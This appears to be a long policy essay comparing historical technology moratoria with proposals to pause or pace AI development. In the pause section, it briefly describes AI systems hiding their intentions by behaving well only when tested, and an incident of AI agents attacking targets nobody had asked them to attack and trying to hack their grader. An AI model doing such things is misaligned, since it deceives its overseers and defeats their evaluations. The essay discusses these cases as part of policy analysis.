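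The remaining bargain, at the World Trade Organization, lasted 31 years and then collapsed. The organisation's agreement on intellectual property barred non-violation complaints for five years from January 1995. In such a complaint, a member argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect, even though the measure breaks no rule. Developing countries feared, for example, that richer ones would use these complaints against controls on drug prices, which the agreement does not mention. Members were supposed to settle how far such complaints should apply during the five years, but never agreed.

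The bar on complaints first expired on 1 January 2000. In November 2001 ministers replaced it with a promise not to bring complaints, and later conferences repeatedly renewed the promise, each time by consensus. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) records that a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed on 30 March 2026 without consensus. The chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said "we ran out of time", according to DT Next's *WTO fails to reach consensus on key e-commerce moratorium reforms*. A separate moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapsed at the same meeting. The WTO's General Council met in October and again took no concrete decisions, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

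Members disagree about what the lapse means. The United States and Switzerland have long held that members can bring complaints once the suspension runs out. Most other members think they must first agree by consensus on how the complaints would work. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, agrees with the majority but accepts that the political promise is gone. The moratorium is best counted as ended, because members stopped renewing that promise.

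The trade and whaling cases are near opposites. A large majority wanted to keep the trade suspension but lost it because renewal required everyone's consent, while most governments that voted on whaling usually wanted the zero limits, which stayed in place by default. Surprisingly, the fragile trade suspension lasted 31 years, perhaps because the few governments that disliked it had little to gain from ending it. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, says that nobody has practical experience of using such complaints for intellectual property. It describes complaints as unlikely after the lapse and offers a guess that members will eventually restore the suspension.

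### Sixteen spells

A spell is one continuous period during which an activity is suspended. Herzog and Parson's twelve cases contain sixteen spells, because in the period they cover, nuclear testing and flu research were each halted twice and American fetal or embryo research three times. In the table, each spell starts when the restraint took effect. A restraint that became a ban counts as continuing, and a breach by one country does not end a spell for everyone else. Lengths are approximate, and continuing spells are measured to December 2026. The last column gives a judgement about whether, when the spell began, an organised group clearly wanted the activity to resume.

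| Suspended activity | In effect | Years | Organised demand at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974–75 | 0.6 | Yes |
| US-funded research on living fetuses | 1974–75 | 1 | Yes |
| Making H5N1 flu more transmissible | 2012–13 | 1 | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, first halt | 1958–61 | 3 | Yes |
| US-funded gain-of-function research | 2014–17 | 3 | Yes |
| EU approvals of modified crops | 1999–2004 | 5 | Yes |
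| US-funded research on in vitro fertilisation | 1980–93 | 13 | Yes |
| Drilling along the US–Mexican boundary | 2001–14 | 13 | Yes |
| Cloning a child | since 1997 | 29 | No |
| US-funded research that destroys embryos | since 1996 | 30 | Yes |
| Non-violation complaints about intellectual property | 1995–2026 | 31 | No |
| Nuclear tests, second halt | since 1991 | 35 | No |
| Commercial whaling | since 1986 | 40 | Yes |
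| Dumping radioactive waste at sea | since 1983 | 43 | Yes |
| Antarctic mining | since 1977 | 49 | No |
| New Antarctic territorial claims | since 1961 | 65 | No |

Nine spells have ended and seven continue. Before March 2026, eight had ended and eight were continuing. The table omits the 2025 gain-of-function halt, which has not yet reached the five-year mark.

Ten of the sixteen spells (about 63 per cent) lasted more than five years, and eight of those (50 per cent of all sixteen) lasted more than fifteen. The European halt on crops fell just short of five years, so it is not among the ten. The trade suspension counts towards both figures because it lasted 31 years before it lapsed.

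No spell lasted between 14 and 29 years. Eight ended sooner, and the other eight continued longer.

The rate at which spells end shows the same pattern, falling as they get longer. The first five years of the sixteen spells add up to about 64 years, during which six spells ended, or roughly 9 per cent a year. Between the fifth and fifteenth years, two ended in a combined 96 years, or 2 per cent a year. After the fifteenth year, one ended in a combined total of about 200 years, or 0.5 per cent a year.

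One explanation is that moratoria become harder to lift the longer they last, because people adapt to them, supporters of the activity leave, and the burden of argument shifts to those who want to resume it. The dumping case appears to fit this explanation.

But the figures would look much the same if moratoria never became harder to end as they aged. Suppose that eight moratoria each have a 30 per cent chance of ending in any year, eight others each have a 0.5 per cent chance, and these chances never change. The share of surviving moratoria that end each year would still fall from about 15 per cent in the first year to under 1.5 per cent in the eleventh, because most of those likely to end would already have ended. The table can't show whether age itself made moratoria harder to end. That takes evidence from the history of each case. The cloning bans, for instance, had overwhelming support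 from the beginning, so their age probably added little to their strength.

Observers have tended to expect long moratoria to break down. In 2016, Herzog and Parson suspected that the situation on cloning was unstable, and they reported that many people thought the whaling regime could not last. Ten years later, both restraints remain in place. Two forecasts prove little, but they suggest that open conflict over a moratorium does not reliably indicate that it will end soon.

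### How much depends on the coding

Many entries in the table could reasonably be dated or counted differently. Counting the drilling halt from the American promise of 1997 makes it 17 years long and raises the fifteen-year share to 56 per cent. Splitting the trade suspension in two when it first expired in 2000 lowers the share to 47 per cent. The American halts of 1980 and 1996 could also count as one restraint with a three-year interruption, which would make it 46 years old.

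How bans are counted matters more. Governments replaced the dumping moratorium with a ban after ten years, and adopted the Antarctic mining ban fourteen years after they first urged restraint. If a moratorium is counted as ending when a ban replaces it, both lasted less than fifteen years and the share falls to 38 per cent. That count may be more useful to someone who was promised a temporary measure, while a company waiting to resume the activity needs to know the total time it is suspended, including any years under a ban.

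The spells are also not independent. Two come from the Antarctic treaty system and three from one American argument about fetuses and embryos. The fetal halt of 1974 led to the rules behind the halt of 1980, and France and the United States stopped testing in the 1990s partly because they followed the example of others. The fifteen-year share is 50 per cent using only the first spell from each of the twelve cases, and 67 per cent using only the last.

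Even if the sixteen cases were independent and fairly chosen, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the fifteen-year share would run from about 25 to 75 per cent. Quoting the 50 per cent figure without that range would be misleading.

Duration also differed greatly between subjects, which the average does not show. Herzog and Parson divide their cases into international diplomacy and controversial science, with eight spells in each. Six of the diplomatic spells lasted more than fifteen years, but only two of the scientific ones did, the embryo rider and the bans on cloning. This fits their expectation that a moratorium on a new activity will be less stable.

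Duration also varied with motive. The three moratoria that Herzog and Parson regard purely as risk management, on gene splicing and flu research, all ended within about three years. Of the five with mixed motives, four continue and one, the European moratorium on genetically modified crops, has ended. A coalition with different objections may last longer because answering one objection leaves the others in place.

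### Which moratoria get counted

Herzog and Parson chose moratoria that had been adopted since about the middle of the twentieth century, that had caused significant American or international debate, and that other scholars had already studied. This selection probably makes moratoria look more durable than they are. Scholars write little about a local halt that ends quietly after six months, but they have written a lot about whaling, partly because the dispute never ended.

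Their criteria exclude moratoria that were proposed but never adopted, such as the global pledge on heritable genome editing. They found eighteen proposed moratoria on climate engineering alone (deliberately altering the climate to counter warming). The shares in the table therefore apply only to adopted moratoria. The chance that a newly proposed one will be in force in fifteen years must be lower than those shares, perhaps much lower.

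There is also a bias in the other direction, since some restraints are hard to notice precisely because they work. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas mentions one that would not appear in a list of moratoria: English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because people widely and wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The gap between 14 and 29 years may also come partly from selection. The sample has no continuing spells that began between about 1997 and 2012, the only ones that could fall within the gap. Younger restraints do exist. The American rider on heritable editing has been in force for eleven years. Harrison describes a de facto moratorium on outdoor university experiments with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It followed the cancellation of a British test by its organisers in 2012 and the end of a Harvard project in Sweden, which opposition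 from Saami and environmental groups helped stop. There was no formal rule, and a start-up and an independent researcher still released small amounts. Adding cases like these would make the short and long groups look less separate.

Earlier writers reached different conclusions largely because they chose different cases. Cook-Deegan looked at American research in 1997 and found suspensions that became bans when the body meant to review them disappeared. This fits fetal and embryo research well, but the European moratorium on genetically modified crops ended without any trusted body settling the dispute. Lieberman, Gray and Groom explained the contrast between the European and whaling moratoria by their purposes. Purpose does seem to matter, but the two moratoria also differed in voting rules and in the commercial power of the people waiting to resume, and two cases are too few to show which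 difference explains the contrast.

Maas concluded that people have held back from technologies more often than their apparent interests would predict. This conclusion is compatible with the table, but it does not address how long restraint lasts.

### Perhaps nobody wanted to resume

Weak demand is the most serious rival explanation for why some moratoria lasted so long. Hardly anyone has campaigned to clone a child, and drilling for oil in Antarctica would probably lose money today. The nuclear powers needed fewer new weapons after the Cold War. A ban can last for decades without being strong if people have little reason to break it.

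In a rough test using the last column of the table, organised demand for the activity at the start of a spell predicts duration better than anything else in the table. Of the eleven spells that began with such demand, three (27 per cent) lasted more than fifteen years, compared with all five that began without it.

The test is flawed because anyone sorting the cases today knows how they ended and can easily find weak demand wherever a restraint lasted. Two entries are especially debatable, since companies did ask about prospecting around Antarctica in 1970 and the United States openly argued for the trade complaints. Moving both cases to the other group raises that group's share to 5 of 13, or 38 per cent. The difference between the groups remains, but with only three weak-demand cases left, there is very little evidence for it.

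The column describes demand at the start because a long restraint can itself destroy demand, as happened to some extent with dumping. Using present demand would confuse cause and effect. A ban can also prevent companies from finding out whether an activity would be profitable, which is partly what happened in Antarctica.

Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology must never have been viable, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. Governments sometimes did think a technology unworkable or too expensive, but in other cases they were responding to treaty commitments, public pressure or disputes between agencies. Harrison gives examples of activists prevailing over powerful commercial interests, including the European halt on modified crops, so restraint is possible even when demand is strong. But that halt lasted less than five years.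 Maas also concedes that restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profitable uses along the way, which mostly amounts to saying that demand was weak.

Whaling, dumping and the embryo rider are therefore the most informative of the long spells, since each began when people had money, equipment or careers at stake. In all three, some opponents also thought the activity wrong in itself. Herzog and Parson find such principled opposition in five of the eleven spells that began with strong demand. Three of those five lasted more than fifteen years, and none of the other six did. The two shorter ones were the American halts on fetal research in 1974 and on in vitro fertilisation in 1980. Opponents of embryo research won a new restraint within three years after the second halt ended.

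## The argument that a pause on AI would become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that even a short pause on AI could turn into an indefinite ban. He wrote the essay for a debate among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom fear that AI could destroy humanity. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would help, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He also thought that people who campaigned for a pause might get an indefinite one even if they didn't want one.

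### Four premises and an estimate

Barnett argues that, historically, moratoria on technologies have either ended quickly or later become indefinite legal bans. He gives three reasons to expect governments to keep extending a pause on AI. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so the pause would continue by default. Unused computing power would build up during the pause, so lifting it would look more dangerous each year. Groups with other aims, such as protecting jobs, could also take over the ban and defend it.

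He put the chance of long restrictions at 10 to 50 per cent. By this he meant laws with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

This figure was his view in 2023, and it isn't an estimate of how often a temporary pause would become permanent. It includes laws that legislators meant to be indefinite from the start, and safety rules so strict that they work as a ban, which he thinks is roughly what happened to American nuclear power. It also combines the chance that governments restrict AI at all with the chance that the restrictions last. If governments were unlikely to adopt any, the same figure would imply a much higher chance that restrictions would last a long time once adopted.

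AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes Barnett's view in its reply, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Barnett had argued that existing institutions might hold AI research back for 50 years by gradually tightening their rules, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic.

### His examples against the record

Barnett's examples of moratoria that ended quickly are the 1974 halt to gene splicing, the 2014 halt to funding for gain-of-function research and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. He cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the restraints on human cloning and heritable genome editing as examples that became indefinite bans. He also uses Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 to show how a government can extend a temporary measure.

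The division into two types is roughly right, since none of the sixteen spells counted earlier lasted between 14 and 29 years. But a moratorium that survives its first few years can still end. The American halt to funding research on in vitro fertilisation and the one on drilling along the Mexican boundary were neither brief nor indefinite, each ending after about 13 years.

His examples of moratoria that became permanent are weaker. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing had collapsed before the treaty that he says codified it, and Germany's moratorium on nuclear power mostly restored an earlier phase-out. There was hardly any organised demand for the kind of cloning that was banned, and the American restriction on heritable gene editing depends on a budget rider that Congress must renew every year. One of the moratoria he counts as short, on gain-of-function research, has also partly returned.

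Whaling and the dumping of radioactive waste would have been better examples for Barnett's argument. Both moratoria became lasting prohibitions even though governments and industries wanted to continue, and a pause on AI would face the same opposition.

### What would count as safe enough?

Barnett doubted that AI companies could prove their systems safe within six months, and thought it might take decades or even centuries. The main difficulty is that an AI system might hide its intentions. If it behaved well only because it had detected a test, its results would look the same as those of a trustworthy system, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. He thought changing this would require an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

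A similar burden of proof kept radioactive dumping suspended after 1985, but ending a pause doesn't have to require proof. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), recommends an approach closer to how governments license nuclear power or commercial flight. A company would make a detailed case that its next system was safe enough, and a neutral third party would check it against clear standards. Each approval would cover one stage of development. Carlsmith, who works for the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, warns that demanding formal proof or near-total consensus can be a mistake, because delay has downsides too.

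Researchers also have more to study than they did in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the point is plausible. If researchers can learn about dangerous systems by studying current ones, much as biologists tested their containment on harmless microbes, a pause on AI might produce the evidence needed to lift it.

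That evidence could equally be a reason to continue the pause. Barnett complained in 2023 that arguments for an AI catastrophe had little connection to how real systems behaved. Amodei now describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident makes Barnett's complaint harder to defend, and a regulator aware of it might well set a higher standard.

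In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a rule allowing development once it met safety standards might be better in theory than a moratorium, but that in practice it could be difficult to specify the criteria precisely enough. Heritable genome editing has had the same problem for decades.

### Unused computing power

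A compute overhang is the gap between the computing power developers could use to train AI and the amount they are using. If a pause stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, the gap would widen. When the pause ended, developers could use all that power at once, and AI might improve very suddenly. Barnett expects people to foresee this jump and so extend the pause repeatedly or lift it very slowly.

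By Barnett's figures, the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the same money would buy 10 to 32 times as much computation after a ten-year pause. Better algorithms would add to this gain. Barnett cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months.

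None of the historical cases works quite like this. During the whaling moratorium, waiting had the opposite effect, because whale populations that recovered could sustain more hunting.

The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. A government could restrict the supply of chips as well as their use. AI Impacts expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. Progress would probably not stop, since people would still want chips for running existing models and for other work. Governments could also raise the permitted size of training runs in steps to avoid a sudden jump. Barnett considers lifting a pause very slowly to be similar in effect to an indefinite moratorium, but a pause lifted over five years would still be temporary.

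An overhang also makes a pause easier to break. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and governments can no longer control the models. Cheap computing power could therefore prolong a pause or shorten it, depending on whether the fear of lifting it or the temptation to cheat grew faster.

### Who would take over the ban?

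The premise about other groups has the best historical support, since people with different objections joined forces behind the moratoria on whaling and dumping.

People already support slowing AI for different reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The post lists possible reasons for wanting a slowdown, including job losses, inequality, cyberattacks and data centres' electricity use. Many of the writer's acquaintances know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because of jobs. Proof that an AI system would never turn on its makers would not reassure someone who expected it to take their job, and might worry them more, because employers would be more willing to use it.

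The poll doesn't show that a majority wants a ban, because people can think AI is moving too fast and still want it to continue. Barnett says a pause could be "hijacked" by these groups, which also assumes that it belongs to the people who fear a catastrophe. Workers who expect to lose their income have their own legitimate reason to support a pause. Their support could still prolong it, though, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to end when AI is safe.

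Bostrom thinks a pause is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a political movement against AI makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. This is a problem for campaigners, because public anger may be the only force strong enough to get a pause adopted.

He also describes how a pause could persist without any such movement. Decision-makers might hesitate each time a launch date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps hesitating at the edge. Even perfectly consistent people could keep postponing if those in charge were always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting, because others would replace them by the time they were old. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the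 date.

### Too permanent and too fragile

Barnett also argues that a long pause would fail unless governments enforced it worldwide, with intrusive surveillance. This seems to be in tension with his warning that a pause would be hard to end.

Barnett argues that a long pause would be hard to sustain because training gets cheaper. He uses an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to suggest that developers will eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, the historical rate of improvement would bring the price back to its original level in seven to ten years. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Barnett compares such countries to tax havens, which persist because each one profits from refusing to cooperate.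 He tentatively concludes that only a "global police state" could sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

The two claims are compatible if they are about different periods, since a pause could outlast its original purpose by twenty years and then collapse. Barnett's estimate covers restrictions that last more than ten years beyond what the market would have produced. He says these need not last forever, and he considers a truly permanent pause possible but not particularly plausible. It is therefore fair to call the pause he predicts "indefinite", but "permanent" is too strong.

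The harms Barnett describes can't all happen in the same future. On his account, a pause eventually fails and AI arrives anyway unless governments build a police state, in which case the pause may last but people lose their freedom. In the comments on his essay, one critic argued that states would almost certainly resume AI development rather than choose totalitarianism, so a pause would raise the risk of tyranny only slightly. Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Such governments are therefore common, but no government has ever ruled the whole world. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) shares his fear and thinks that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium would make permanent tyranny much more likely.

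AI Impacts replies that countries have held back technologies for about fifty years with ordinary institutions. No nuclear reactor that the United States began building after 1978 was finished until 2023. AI Impacts says this was mainly because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical. The country did not become a dictatorship, and the rest of its economy kept growing. AI Impacts cites climate engineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers as other examples. It argues that stopping an invention is easier than stopping its spread, since most innovation happens in a few places and doesn't simply move abroad when regulators suppress it.

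These examples make it plausible that a technology can be restrained without a police state, but some are weaker than others. Regulators stopped the American nuclear industry from growing, but existing reactors kept supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity. AI Impacts also cites biological weapons, but concedes that the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing treaties against doing so. The reply also affects Barnett's argument, because if ordinary regulators can hold AI back for fifty years, a pause is less likely to lead to tyranny but more likely to become permanent.

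Carlsmith questions the assumption that every country would want to cheat. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. It has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if its rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Even a selfish government might then prefer to go slowly, so both countries would have some reason to keep the agreement without outside enforcement. Carlsmith acknowledges that the agreement would still break down if one leader thought the danger was imaginary.

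### Advocates of a long pause

Some people who want a pause would be pleased if it became permanent, so warning them that it might never end doesn't give them a reason to drop it. Barnett quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential writers on AI risk, who demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. Another participant in the 2023 debate wanted a moratorium that would lead to lasting restrictions on dangerous systems and permanent oversight of any that were not rigorously proved safe.

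Whether a pause would become permanent matters to supporters who want AI eventually and back a pause to make it safer. They may be helping to build restrictions that others in the coalition intend to keep. Yudkowsky stated that intention openly, so nobody could complain, as the whaling governments did, of being promised a temporary measure.

Other critics think the greater danger is a pause too short to matter. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group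 would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland's plan is a bargaining moratorium that includes a plan for what to do if negotiations fail. The Antarctic parties had no such plan when they urged restraint on mining in 1977, and they continued that restraint even after the mining convention it was meant to precede was abandoned. A government following Lifland's plan would have a reason to restart AI development if negotiations collapsed, though it would still have to decide when that had happened.

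A pause on AI could become permanent, or it could end before anyone has solved the safety problem, and a measure that guards against one of these dangers tends to increase the other. A fixed end date prevents the pause from becoming permanent but may arrive too early. If the pause instead lasts until a condition is met, researchers have the time they need, but opponents of AI can keep it in place after the work is done.

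### How the current proposals would end

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause Advocacy*, a reference page on the movement, contrasts this request with the institute's next major statement, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories and called the measure a moratorium. "Moratorium" is the better term here because the Statement sets conditions for ending the ban.

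The Statement's conditions closely resemble the "broad societal consensus" that scientists required for heritable genome editing in 2015, and they have the same weakness. The Statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who favours stopping, suggests a clearer threshold for public support. In *Full speed ahead*, he says requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could be counted, but nobody has the authority to hold a world referendum, and governments would dispute any substitute.

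The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so it has no exit terms. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a certain level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. Leaving out the details probably made the letter easier to sign. But if governments first use these tools in an emergency, they may have to write the exit terms in a hurry, or adopt a halt without any.

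*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) comes closest to setting a fixed time limit. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. After a company developed a much more capable model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve later ones. A government agency could increase the wait substantially.

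Each wait would end automatically, so resumption would be the default. But if the agency used its discretion to raise the wait to several years, it would come close to banning the use of new models in AI research without legislators ever having voted for a ban. Whether that restriction lasted would depend largely on whether the increase expired or stayed in force until the agency reversed it. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. That power has no time limit, so Barnett's fear of regulation that gradually becomes a ban applies more to it than to the waiting period.

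A leaked Anthropic draft from October 2026 contained a more measurable test than "unacceptable risk". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone would still have to forecast the harm, and experts on altered flu viruses have never agreed on how to do that for rare disasters.

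Anthropic has also adopted some limits. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving its successors. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. The company has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough.

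| Proposal or measure | Activity suspended | What would end the suspension | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | A date, at least six months away | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
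| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | A government agency |
| Amodei's proposed power to block models | Training or releasing a particular model | A finding that the risk is acceptable | The government |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next models | January 2027, if the company is satisfied | Anthropic |

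Like the scientists in 1974, Anthropic judges its own progress and wants to resume, so its voluntary measures are unlikely to become permanent. Critics have attacked them for being too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Delaying each by fourteen days would add only 84 days in total.

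Lifland views the waiting period more favorably but also finds it too short. The AI Futures Project's model projects that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue during it. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, but the projected delays are far shorter than a permanent ban.

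### Where AI differs from the precedents

Commercial demand for AI is far stronger than it was for Antarctic oil or cloned children. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that paused even briefly could lose its position. Barnett thinks a country that developed AI while others waited might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. AI Impacts answers that policymakers don't know this. They hear the claim from people with something to sell, and have heard similar promises about other technologies.

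A government might exempt national security from a pause on AI, because armies also want more capable AI and have no obvious substitute for it. Governments have suspended nuclear testing despite its military value, but weapons laboratories could use computer simulation instead. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption would push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. The civilian pause could then become permanent while the most dangerous development continued.

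AI also already has users. In 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and it restored access after several weeks, according to Fortune. A pause on training stronger models would not necessarily take existing ones away, so most users might hardly notice it at first. Their subscriptions would keep the companies in business, the engineers employed and the data centres running. AI companies could sell today's models for years while campaigning to be allowed to train better ones, so they are less likely to lose interest in resuming than the governments that once dumped radioactive waste were.

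The falling cost of developing AI has only a partial precedent in earlier moratoria. Whaling ships and deep-water drilling rigs did not halve in price every two or three years. Gene editing became much easier after 2012, and He Jiankui defied the restraint on heritable editing in 2018. The restraint survived because a clinic following him would still have needed embryos, patients and doctors.

The ease of copying AI models weakens the comparison most. Norway has hunted whales since 1993 without making it easier for anyone else to hunt them, and France's nuclear tests did not give other countries a bomb. But a trained AI model is a file, so if one government or company broke a pause and someone stole or published the model, people everywhere could have it within days. The older moratoria could continue even if a few countries ignored them, but a pause on AI might not survive the first serious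 breach.

One difference that favours restraint is that training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, and only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. Governments could watch those companies more easily than thousands of laboratories. Carlsmith also sees controlling computing power as promising, but thinks that restrictions lasting several decades would be hard to sustain. Governments can withdraw when their leaders change, and it is difficult to verify that nobody is working on better algorithms.

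## How long a deferral of AI succession would last, and whether waiting is neutral

A pause on AI differs from a deferral of AI succession, although people often discuss them as one. Most supporters of a pause have in mind a development halt, in which governments would stop anyone from building AI capable enough to take humanity's place. In a handover halt, governments would let people build and use such AI, for instance to find new medicines, but would not let it replace humanity or take over human authority. Both halts would defer succession but face different opponents.

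| | Development halt | Handover halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the forbidden thing | AI companies, armies, people hoping for cures or wealth | A small group of successionists |
| Who could break the rule | A government or company with enough computing power | Any organisation that lets AI make its decisions |
| Who would vote to end it | Humans, many of whom expect to gain from AI | Humans, who would be giving up their own authority |

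### Open demand and quiet delegation

A development halt would have powerful opponents from the start, and most of the historical moratoria that faced organised demand ended within fifteen years.

Merely slowing AI would not defer succession for long. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates a long-term global moratorium, which needs an international agreement and strict enforcement, from ordinary regulation, which slows development without such an agreement. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A leading developer that pauses to take precautions will resume when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because if governments enforce it well, nobody can continue the work elsewhere.

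Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their treaty has no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says he thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

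Hardly anyone openly wants the handover to AI that a halt would forbid. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel (2026) describes AI successionists, who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They believe AI could become morally better than people, so they think it wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values, and they see any delay as a loss. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told a former congressman that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that successionist ideas are gaining momentum, but they start from a very small base.

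Only humans would vote on whether to end a halt on AI development or a halt on handing authority to AI. This may do little to preserve a development halt, since many voters expect AI to make them richer or healthier. But voting to end a handover halt would mean giving up their own authority, and perhaps their descendants' existence, for the benefit of beings that have no vote. Few electorates would agree to that. The formal ban on a handover could last as long as the bans on cloning a child, for much the same reason.

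Capable AI systems already in use would create pressure the other way. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, William MacAskill described AI making decisions for a growing share of society, with a handful of companies deciding how much discretion it has. This could continue even if nobody wanted succession. A hospital might let AI allocate its beds because it does the job better, and a ministry might let it draft the budget. The loss of human authority would be harder to detect than the killing of a whale, because no single act of delegation brings it about. A handover halt could therefore stay in law for generations while AI gradually acquired the authority that the law was supposed to protect.

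### Ten thousand years of moral philosophy

The long reflection is the best-known argument for a long deferral. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages for humanity. It first reaches existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and then fulfils its potential. Ord guessed that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on reflection before making major irreversible changes. People would need only to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aims before each irreversible step, even if the whole inquiry was unfinished.

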